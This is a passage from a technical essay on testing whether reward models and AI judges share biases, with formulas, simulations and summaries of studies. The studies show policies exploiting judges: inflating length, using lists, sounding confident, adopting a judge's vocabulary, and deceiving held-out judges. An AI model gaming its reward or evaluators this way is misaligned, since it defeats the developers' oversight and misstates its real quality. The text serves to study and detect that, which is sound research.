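The argument also applies to gains. Suppose the sample has equal numbers of responses from the starting and current policies, and the two policies never give the same response. If h is 0.15 for the current policy's responses and −0.15 for the starting policy's, it averages zero, as the proof requires, but it changes the true gain by 0.30 without changing any score.

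Afrin and Shihab also work out how agreement relates to the error in a panel's average. They split each judge's error into a shared component and an independent one. For four judges whose errors have a total variance of 1, their formulas give the following.

| Variance of the shared component | Variance of the error in the panel's average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
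| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean. As the judges have more of their error in common, they agree more closely and their average becomes less reliable. A developer who discards judges until the rest agree could easily make the average less reliable.

We can get around the proof with either a measurement from outside the panel or an assumption about the form of the shared errors. CARE, a method that Zhao, Shin and colleagues published in 2026, uses the second approach. It models judges' scores as a mixture of hidden quality and hidden confounders, such as a shared preference for some style. If its assumptions about how quality and confounders are structured are right, it can recover quality without any correct answers.

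There is little evidence so far that CARE improves on a plain average. Afrin and Shihab tried several ways of combining five judges to choose among 32 candidate answers for each of 120 school-level mathematics problems. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems and CARE for 9.2%. The confidence interval for the difference ran from CARE being 5.0 percentage points worse to 3.3 points better. Only about 3% of the candidate answers, which came from a small model, were correct, so it would have been hard for any method to show an advantage.

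### Biases that are nearly shared

Suppose four judges all reward long answers, but to different degrees, so that their gains are too high by 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. With 100 prompts and the usual noise, the non-centrality parameter is 4 and the test has about a 36% chance of rejecting. With 1,000 prompts, the parameter is 40 and rejection is almost certain. The test would then alert the developers to a real problem, but only because the size of the bias differs between judges.

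If the developers respond to the rejection by dropping the two judges at the extremes, the remaining pair agree perfectly and are both 0.30 too high. The estimate is as wrong as before, but the test no longer rejects. Developers who remove or recalibrate judges until J is small may therefore remove the only evidence of a shared bias.

To see how power depends on the degree of sharing, suppose that the four biases are random and have a standard deviation of 0.1 across the kinds of panel that developers might build. Some fraction of their variance comes from a component common to all four proxies, and the rest is independent. With 1,000 prompts, a variance of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5, the expected non-centrality parameter is

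$$\frac{1{,}000\times 3\times 0.1^2}{0.5}\times(\text{unshared fraction})=60\times(\text{unshared fraction})$$

The 3 is the number of independent differences among four proxies. This calculation gives the following figures.

| Fraction of bias variance shared | Expected non-centrality | Power at that value | Typical error in the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 12 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
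| 90% | 6 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the error that the biases cause in the estimate. This standard deviation doubles from the first row to the last, while the test's power falls from near certainty to the false-alarm rate. Independent biases are easy to detect and partly cancel in the average, which is not true of shared biases.

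The power column uses the expected value of the non-centrality parameter, but in practice some panels would have more uneven biases than others. If the biases are normally distributed, averaging over them lowers the first three figures to 0.95, 0.67 and 0.46 and hardly changes the other two. So even with 80% of the variance shared, the test would detect a conflict in about two panels out of three.

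Power declines slowly at first because 1,000 prompts can reveal small differences. More prompts would reveal smaller ones, but with 99% of the variance shared, an 80% chance of rejection takes about 18,000 prompts. The unshared part of each bias would then have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and other small faults would matter just as much. Even the 5% scale error in the earlier example shifts a gain by more than 0.01, so developers could not tell a nearly shared bias from ordinary miscalibration.

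Ignoring gaps below 0.10, as suggested earlier, creates a similar problem. With 99% sharing, the gaps will nearly always be below 0.10 even when the shared bias is several times larger. A small gap is harmless in itself, but it doesn't limit how large the proxies' shared error can be.

Adding more proxies of the same kind barely helps. At 99% sharing, going from four proxies to eight raises the expected non-centrality parameter from 0.6 to 1.4, but it also raises the threshold from 7.81 to 14.07, so power only increases from 0.09 to about 0.11. Adding a proxy without the shared bias helps far more. If three proxies are 0.30 too high and the fourth is unbiased, the non-centrality parameter with 1,000 prompts is 135, and the test will reject. Developers may still blame the wrong proxy, as in the earlier example with a correctness check.

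### Shared noise makes the test sharper

The test can still work when the proxies have correlated errors. All the judges may overrate the answers to some prompts and underrate the answers to others, but this shared noise averages to zero over prompts. As in the four-proxy example, it moves all the gains together, which makes a gap between them easier to detect.

In the main example, the noise correlation is 0.5. Changing it while keeping the gains and variances the same gives these results:

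| Noise correlation | J | Standard error of the gap between two proxies | Standard error of the estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.83 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 13.66 | 0.100 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 68.3 | 0.045 | 0.096 |

The test misses the fourth proxy's excess of 0.30 when the noise is independent, but the excess is unmistakable with a correlation of 0.9.

Shared noise makes the estimated gain less certain, as the last column shows, but the standard error includes that uncertainty, and collecting more prompts reduces it. Neither is true of a shared bias. Suppose the true gain is 0.20 and four proxies all show 0.50 because of a shared bias of 0.30. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. With 10,000 prompts, it runs from about 0.48 to 0.52. Both intervals miss the true gain, and the additional data only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

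A high correlation between two judges' errors is therefore ambiguous. It could come from shared noise, which the test handles well, or accompany a shared bias, which the test cannot detect. The same preference can also cause both. If both judges favor confident wording, the resulting errors may average out over the starting policy's responses, only some of which are confident, but become a bias once nearly every response is confident.

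### What the covariances add

The tetrad conditions, which compare products of covariances between proxies, can detect some shared errors that have not yet affected any gain. Take four proxies that all respond to quality with a slope of 1, and let quality have a variance of 1 across pairs of responses. If the errors are independent, all six covariances are 1. Now let proxies 1 and 2 also have errors with a covariance of 0.3, perhaps because the same company trained both. Then

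$$\sigma_{12}\sigma_{34}=1.3\times1=1.3,\qquad \sigma_{13}\sigma_{24}=\sigma_{14}\sigma_{23}=1$$

and the conditions fail. Developers could find this out before training starts and avoid counting the two proxies as separate witnesses.

If every pair of proxies has an error covariance of 0.3, however, all six covariances are 1.3 and all three products are 1.69, so the tetrad conditions hold exactly. A model with one hidden quality fits the data, but its estimate of the variance of quality is 1.3 instead of 1.

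An error shared by all four proxies can still break the conditions if it affects them unevenly. Suppose length has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality, and proxies 1 and 2 reward it with a weight of 0.8 while proxies 3 and 4 use 0.2. The first product is then 1.71 and the other two are 1.35. Apart from rare coincidences, the conditions hold only if the ratio of a proxy's weight on length to its response to quality is the same for all four. Similarly, in the comparison of gains, only the uneven part of a bias affects J.

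Sunkavalli proves a related result for panels that include outside reference measurements, or anchors. Suppose a second hidden factor has the same weight in every judge and every anchor. The covariances are then identical to those of a model that lacks this factor but has a larger variance of quality. Sunkavalli calls this harmless for the paper's main purpose, estimating how strongly an anchor's errors correlate with those the judges share, because that estimate does not change. But it matters to anyone who wants to measure quality, because a real bias of this form, Sunkavalli writes, "would be silently credited as quality".

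An error that all the judges share and the anchors do not have is detectable in principle. With at least three anchors, each pair gives its own estimate of the variance of quality, and these estimates should agree if the model is right. Sunkavalli simulated how often a test of this agreement, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, would detect a fairly strong error that affected every judge equally:

| Items scored | Power |
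|---|---|
| 500 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

These figures assume that the shared error affects none of the anchors, and even then the test is almost useless at 500 items. This weakness is specific to this kind of fault. When a weaker unwanted factor affected some anchors more than others, the same test had a power of 0.50 with 500 items and 0.99 with 2,000.

The judges' own covariances are more informative when the unwanted factor affects the judges unevenly. With 500 items, Sunkavalli's test of whether all the covariances between judges are equal had a power of 0.91 when the judges' weights on that factor varied widely, 0.23 when they varied moderately, and 0.04 when they varied slightly, which is no better than chance. With 2,000 items, power rose to 0.93 for moderate variation and 0.11 for slight variation. A pass with a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence even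 against the uneven errors that this test can detect.

Knowing which judges come from the same model family helps more. If judges from the same family share an error, the covariances within families should be larger than those between families. In simulations with six judges from three families and 4,000 items, a test of this difference raised a false alarm in 4 of 100 panels without a family error and detected the error in all 100 panels at every strength that Sunkavalli tried. Developers can run the test using only the judges' scores and a list of which models are related, if at least one family has two or more judges and there is another family for comparison.

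This test can also miss errors shared across families. Judges from different companies may all use the same prompt template, and any error from the template can raise the covariances within and between families by the same amount. Sunkavalli advises against using the paper's estimator on such panels, whatever the diagnostic tests indicate. Panels of AI judges often share a template or a rubric, since that is the easiest way to make their scores comparable.

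## How much error do real reward models and AI judges share?

Reward models and AI judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of questions, on which researchers count how often two models both get the same question wrong. The J-test depends on how much training inflates each proxy's average score, which researchers have measured far less.

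### Nine judges, about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families as judges, using 1,000 items from each of three similar datasets. In the main dataset, MNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

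For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. φ is 1 if two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if their errors overlap as often as expected by chance. On MNLI, φ averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

To convert this into a number of votes, suppose that k judges all have errors with variance σ² and that every pair has correlation φ. The error in their average then has variance

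$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(k-1)\varphi}{k}$$

The average of n independent judges would have an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of *effective votes*:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the equivalent number of votes can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

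Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses, a task closer to what a reward proxy does. The last column below gives the accuracy majority voting would reach if the judges had the same individual error patterns but made their errors independently.

| Dataset | Average φ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
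| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, but on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label, which no check for disagreement could flag. Their shared mistakes leaned toward "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items but made up 51% of the wrong labels on items that every judge missed.

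Some questions are harder than others, which alone would make errors coincide. To measure this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' output more random all left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94.

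Judges from different developers also shared errors. The average correlation between judges' errors was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same model family than for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. A panel of the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 independent votes, less than the full panel of nine judges was worth.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favors people because it treats the majority human label as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make does not count as an error.

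### The same pattern across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, using a much larger set of models answering multiple-choice questions. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard with more answer options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

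They then estimated what makes two models agree on errors. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added 13.5. Two accurate models from different companies may therefore share more errors than two average models from the same company.

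Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will often agree even if they are unrelated. The researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected from independent models and divide by the most that could remain:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

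They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes were more alike among more accurate models, and question difficulty did not appear to explain much of this trend. If the trend has continued, panels of newer judges will share more error than Kohli's panel, which used models from 2024 and 2025.

Faulty answer keys make models appear to share more errors than they do. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and some of this agreement arose from flaws in the test.

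Reward proxies produce scores instead of choosing among options, so numerical forecasts are a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. The paper cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Even very different models would have correlated forecasting errors, though, because a surprising outcome shifts all their errors in the same direction.

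Judges can also share errors with the model they grade. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

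This favouritism cancels out of the calibrated gain if a judge overrates the starting and current policies equally. It would bias the gain if training made the policy more like its judges, which seems plausible when their scores are the reward.

### What ensembles of reward models cured

Two 2023 papers tested whether using several reward models could prevent over-optimisation. The first, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used reward models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. An ensemble nearly always did better than a single reward model. Conservative ways of combining the scores prevented over-optimisation entirely in best-of-n selection and, with a small KL penalty, in reinforcement learning. Simply averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation when 25% of the preference labels were wrong.

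Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had a less hopeful result. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different seeds, then trained each copy five times on the same preference data. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary responses, but they diverged on the responses that optimisation produced.

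The way these reward models diverged is the closest published evidence to what a J-test would use. When the researchers selected responses with one reward model, the others gave those responses lower average scores. Models from the same pretrained copy as the selecting model gave scores closer to its own, while those from other copies scored the responses significantly lower. A test on gains could therefore detect some over-optimisation even among proxies that differ only in their seeds, though it would detect less if they also shared a pretrained copy.

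Combining five reward models built from different pretrained copies also worked better than combining five built from the same copy. In one best-of-n summarization test, the selected summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with different copies, 87.3% with the same copy and 85.3% with a single reward model.

Some failures survived in every ensemble:

- When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data.
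- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes as improvements. Their explanation is that training moves the policy far from the preference data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This is direct evidence of a bias that proxies share under optimisation. But the bias may not have been equally strong in all of them. Lists reached about 50% for the ensemble and for only three of the policies trained on a single member. Some of that variation could be due to chance in the training runs, but if the members did reward lists to different degrees, there would have been a difference for a J-test to detect.

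The source of the labels probably explains much of the difference between the two papers. The first paper used synthetic preference labels, so its reward models could not learn human raters' habits from them. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, so every reward model trained on them could learn any preference the raters had for long or neatly formatted answers.

The same problem can affect the model that researchers use to check the others. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more over-optimisation. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) again tested ensembles of reward models that differed only in seed, and their own design generally did better. But they trained their reference model on the same preference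 data as the proxies, so their experiment can't show errors that come from those data.

### Biases inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called its base model, on preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied what reward models inherit from their base models. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

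Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". Two reward models differed in this way even though the same developer had trained them on the same preference data. The base models had the same leanings before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, then levelled off. With about 100,000 preference pairs it became small, but a comparison with a third base model, Qwen, still showed a gap with that much data. Reward models from another team still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method preserves more of the base model. Switching between two sources of preference data made little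 difference.

A panel built entirely on Gemma would therefore have a common leaning that a J-test could not detect. Adding Llama models could expose the difference between the two families, but the scores would not show which family's leaning is closer to what people want. One-word answers are also very different from the responses a policy produces in training.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *HARVE*. Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs across 13 categories, and each pair has a good response and a "hacked" one that is polished but flawed. The table shows how often eight open reward models preferred the good response in three of those categories.

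| Flaw in the hacked response | Worst reward model | Best reward model | Models below 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type of fake or unsupported authority | 34% | 98% | 2 of 8 |
| Missing caveats | 21% | 77% | 4 of 8 |
| One type of broken reasoning | 46% | 79% | 7 of 8 |

The first flaw causes errors in some reward models but hardly affects others, so their scores should visibly conflict. The third affects nearly all of them, so it is a better candidate for a shared bias.

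Two of the reward models were built on Llama 3.2 at the same size, but one preferred the good response over one with missing caveats 76% of the time, and the other only 21%. Evidently the base model doesn't fully determine a reward model's errors. The two models differ in both data and training method, so the comparison can't separate the effects of each, but it suggests that the small effect of preference data in Christian and colleagues' experiment may not extend to other faults.

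### Four judges with an effective size of 1.5

Afrin and Shihab applied the effective-votes formula, adjusted for unequal variances, to continuous scores. Their panel had four reward models: two from the DeBERTa family, one built on Gemma, and one built on Mistral. The panel's effective sizes were 1.56 and 1.49 for responses from two small language models. Pairs of DeBERTa models had effective sizes of only 1.09 to 1.16.

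These figures probably overstate how much error the reward models share. Nobody knew the true quality of the responses, so the researchers measured each error as the difference from a fifth reward model's score. Afrin and Shihab prove that any noise in that fifth score enters all four measured errors equally and looks exactly like shared error.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the four reward models have completely independent errors with a variance of 1, and that the fifth has independent noise with the same variance. Each measured error then has a variance of 2, and each pair has a covariance of 1. The correlation is 0.5, and the effective size is

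$$\frac{4}{1+3\times0.5}=1.6$$

Four independent judges would thus appear to be worth only 1.6 judges, close to what Afrin and Shihab measured. The noise in their fifth score could well be that large. When they compared two outside reward models from different families, the two models' rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

The audit on 120 mathematics problems, in which CARE did no better than a plain average, avoids this problem because software can check the final answers. Five judges together chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). They also reduced overstatement, the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds its quality, by 0.107 on the calibrated scale (confidence interval 0.080 to 0.139).

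The five judges must therefore have made some errors that they didn't all share, because averaging can't reduce shared errors. But averaging missed most of the possible improvement. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, and the plain average picked a correct one for only 10%. Choosing among 32 answers is also much weaker optimisation than a typical reinforcement learning run.

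### Why these correlations don't give the test's power

The J-test compares the judges' average errors, but calculating a correlation subtracts those averages first. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 therefore doesn't measure the fraction of bias that proxies share, and it doesn't show that the J-test has ample power.

Two judges that both overrate every response from the current policy by 0.30 can therefore have uncorrelated errors, even though their bias is identical. A high correlation may come only from shared noise, which doesn't harm the test. An effective size of two makes the judges' average less precise, but the judges may or may not share a bias.

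A fixed test set also doesn't show which errors a policy will learn to exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with a reward model and a length penalty. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

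A proof shows that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the evaluator knows the true reward for each response. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to examine responses from the optimised policy. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published bias-reduction methods, and none came with enough evidence to confirm that it had succeeded.

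Proxies that seem independent on a benchmark may still share errors during training. Four proxies may fail on different benchmark items, yet all reward confidence once a length penalty pushes the policy toward confident answers. The J-test's power is determined by the fraction of bias the proxies share. To estimate that fraction, researchers would need to measure each proxy's gain and the true gain at several points in many training runs. No published study appears to report these measurements for a varied panel.

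### Which differences between proxies help most

Changing the fine-tuning seed is the weakest way to make reward models differ. It helps and takes little extra compute, but the resulting models share a base model and preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that changing the pretraining seed works better when a policy is optimised against the reward models. However, this requires pretraining a new model for each seed, and the failures with lists and length remained.

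The evidence is mixed on whether changing the preference data reduces shared error. Christian and colleagues found that it had little effect on inherited values, but the two Llama 3.2 reward models in Liu and colleagues' benchmark had very different weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of one dataset. As a policy trained against one of the models moved away from its starting point, the two models' scores diverged. New data from the same raters can reveal errors caused by a limited sample, but it can't remove preferences that those raters share.

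There is stronger evidence that using a different base model reduces shared error, because Christian and colleagues changed the base model while holding the data and settings fixed. The benefit is also limited, since models from different families in Kohli's panel shared almost as many errors as models from the same family.

I would put a different kind of measurement first, such as running a program's tests alongside a reward model and an AI judge, because the reasons a program fails its tests have little to do with why a judge likes confident prose. The supporting experiments are few and less controlled. PaLM 2's evaluations revealed over-optimisation that a trained reward model's scores did not show, and Mahmoud and colleagues' judges reversed their verdict without the rubric. Neither experiment measured how much bias the two kinds of proxy shared.

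Developers will have more trouble calibrating varied measurements and will see more conflicts unrelated to over-optimisation. These problems are still preferable to having four reward models that agree because they were trained on ratings from the same people.

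## What changes when the policy is trained against the proxies?

Training can turn a proxy's random errors into a bias. A proxy may overrate as many of the starting policy's responses as it underrates, but a policy trained against it learns to produce the overrated ones. If the objective is an average of all the proxies, training can give them all the same bias, which the J-test cannot detect.

### Selecting for a high score also selects for error

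Gao and colleagues calculated that, with ordinary noise, only part of a selected response's high score is real quality, and the rest is luck. Their formula is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of their heaviest animals' advantage the offspring will keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of questions.

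In an invented example, quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed over the starting policy's responses, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, so its variance is 2. The highest of 64 independent standard normal values averages about 2.34, so best-of-64 selection gives an average score of 2.34 × √2 = 3.31. Quality accounts for half the variance in scores, so it makes up half of this average, or 1.66, and error makes up the other half. The proxy was unbiased over the starting policy's responses, but after selection the average score is twice the true gain in quality.

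The correlation between score and quality also falls, from 0.71 among the starting responses to 0.41 among the selected ones. Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of breakdown in correlation to define reward hacking.

Stronger selection increases both halves, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives √(2 log n) as an upper bound on the expected maximum of n standard normal values, which the maximum approaches as n grows. Doubling the 2.34 would take several hundred thousand responses per prompt.

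Now suppose there are four proxies, and the error of proxy k is

$$e_k=c+u_k$$

where c is an error that all four make on the same response and $u_k$ belongs to proxy k alone. Each part has a variance of 0.5. Here c varies from response to response and averages zero over the starting policy's responses, so at the start it is shared noise and not a shared bias.

When quantities are jointly normal with mean zero, selecting for a high value of an objective S changes the average of any other quantity X to

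$$E[X\mid\text{selected}]=M_n\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,S)}{\operatorname{sd}(S)}$$

where $M_n$ is the expected maximum, 2.34 for n = 64. Selecting on proxy 1 alone has these effects:

| Quantity | Covariance with proxy 1 | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 2 | 3.31 |
| Proxies 2, 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 2.49 |
| True quality | 1 | 1.66 |

Every average was zero before selection, so the last column also gives the gains. With 100 prompts and one response per prompt from each policy, the gap of 0.83 between proxy 1 and the others is more than seven standard errors, and the J-test will almost certainly reject. But the three held-out proxies also overstate the true gain by 0.83, because selecting on proxy 1 favoured responses with a high c, which raises all four scores.

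### Averaging all the proxies hides the bias

Developers might instead select on the average of the four proxies. The average contains less error than any one proxy, and the gain in true quality rises to 1.84. However, the expected gain on every proxy is now 2.99, which overstates the true gain by 1.15. Because the expected gains are equal, the J-test rejects no more often than its usual 5%.

The shared error $c$ accounts for 0.92 of that excess, and the independent proxy-specific errors account for the other 0.23. Selection favours responses that several proxies happen to overrate at once, so it raises the average of every $u_k$ by the same amount.

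Optimising the average of several proxies can give them a shared bias even when their errors start out independent, as they might if the proxies came from different companies and used different data. If there are four proxies with independent errors of variance 1, selecting on their average raises each proxy by 2.62 but the true reward by only 2.10, so the proxies share a bias of 0.52.

Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this overstatement that holds even if the errors aren't normal, as long as large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If the error in the average has variance v, the highest average score overstates the response's quality by at most √(2v log n) in expectation, apart from any offset for the prompt. In the example with shared error, the limit is 2.28, about twice the actual overstatement. In their simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation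 and n, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

The gains agree exactly only if every proxy's error has the same covariance with the objective. This is true when the proxies have equal weights, equal error variances and equal error correlations. Suppose instead that the four errors are independent but have variances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. Selecting on the plain average then raises the first three proxies by 2.36 each and the noisy one by 3.41, while true quality again rises by 2.10. The noisy proxy rises more because its error varies more, and the J-test can detect the difference.

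Developers might respond by giving the noisy proxy less weight. Weighting each proxy by the inverse of its error variance makes the objective as accurate as possible. However, the covariance between a proxy's error and the objective is the proxy's weight times its error variance, so these weights make the covariance the same for all four proxies. Each proxy shows a gain of 2.52, while the true gain is 2.18. The same happens with correlated errors, because the weights that minimise the error in the average also equalise these covariances. A more accurate objective can therefore leave no disagreement between the proxies for the J-test to detect.

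### From selection to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty selects for error in the same way. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{S/\beta}$, where S is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If S and another quantity X are jointly normal, this raises the average of X by Cov(X, S)/β. Training against proxy 1 then raises proxy 1, the held-out proxies and true quality in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, as best-of-n does.

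That ratio stays the same however strong the optimisation is, so developers need the version of the J-test that compares the sizes of gains rather than their ratios across checkpoints. True quality also keeps rising. In this model, a rejection means that the proxies overstate the gain, but training may still be improving the policy.

Real errors can be much less regular. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that optimisation can make a rare error common. Suppose 1% of the starting policy's responses contain a flaw that one proxy scores so highly that it always ranks a flawed response first. A set of 64 responses has a 47% chance of including at least one with the flaw, so best-of-64 raises the flaw's frequency from 1% to 47%. If the flaw inflates the proxy's score by 5 points, the proxy's average bias rises from 0.05 to about 2.4. A sample of the starting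 policy's responses would give little sign that the bias could grow this much.

Wahi also recommends subtracting the starting policy's gap between proxy and true reward from the current policy's gap, much as calibrated gains already do. The same check applies when developers optimise a prompt without changing the model's weights. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of answers that a judge approved for their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

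The real share of a gain can be far below the half in the example. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against AI judges that had no reference answers. The judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 settings. When the reward was based on actual correctness instead, the larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points.

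The formulas also describe an ideal optimiser. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) reports an experiment in which one reward model chose the training pairs and a second, held out of training, measured the result. The gain on the second model was about half of what the ideal policy would have achieved at the same distance from the starting policy. The example therefore indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in a real run.

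### Keep some proxies out of the objective

Developers who want to use the J-test should leave at least one proxy out of the objective. Suppose best-of-64 picks the response with the highest average score on one, two, three or all four of the earlier proxies with partly shared errors. The last column is for a 5% test on 100 prompts, with one response per prompt from each policy.

| Proxies in the objective | Their gain | Gain on held-out proxies | True gain | Chance of rejection |
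|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.31 | 2.49 | 1.66 | nearly 1 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 2.72 | 1.82 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.99 | none | 1.84 | 0.05 |

Training against three proxies instead of four lowers true quality by only 0.02 and raises the chance of rejection from 0.05 to 0.58. Holding out two lowers true quality by 0.07 and makes rejection almost certain. Holding out two seems better to me, since developers can then also check whether the held-out proxies agree with each other.

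If the held-out proxies agree with each other, it is natural to suspect the proxies in the objective. But in every row with held-out proxies, they agree with each other and still overstate the gain by 0.83 to 0.91, so their gain is better read as an optimistic estimate. When the proxies' errors are fully independent, a held-out proxy is right on average. With three such proxies in the objective, the fourth proxy and true quality both rise by 2.03.

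The best proxy to hold out is therefore the one whose errors overlap least with those of the others, even if it is somewhat noisier, because adding prompts reduces noise but not shared bias. A stronger judge of the same kind may not be different enough. Mahmoud and colleagues found that policies exploited about seven times as many errors in a weak training judge as in a strong one, but the errors fell into the same categories in nearly the same proportions. About a third of them came from accepting an answer that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion.

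A policy can fool a judge even when that judge is held out of the training objective. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose outputs deceived both the judge that supplied the reward and judges that did not.

Developers' decisions can also make a held-out proxy part of the objective. If they run training 16 times and keep the run with the highest held-out score, they select for that proxy's errors just as best-of-16 would. Hu and Tang measured how much repeated selection can inflate a score. After their models had repeatedly revised their instructions using the same 16 questions, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on new ones by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. More questions helped because the error came from the choice of questions, but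 they would not correct a judge that makes the same mistake on every question.

### Penalising disagreement removes the signal

Some developers already use disagreement between proxies, but as part of the reward. They lower a response's reward when the proxies disagree about it, so that the policy cannot profit from fooling just one of them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common versions from one formula:

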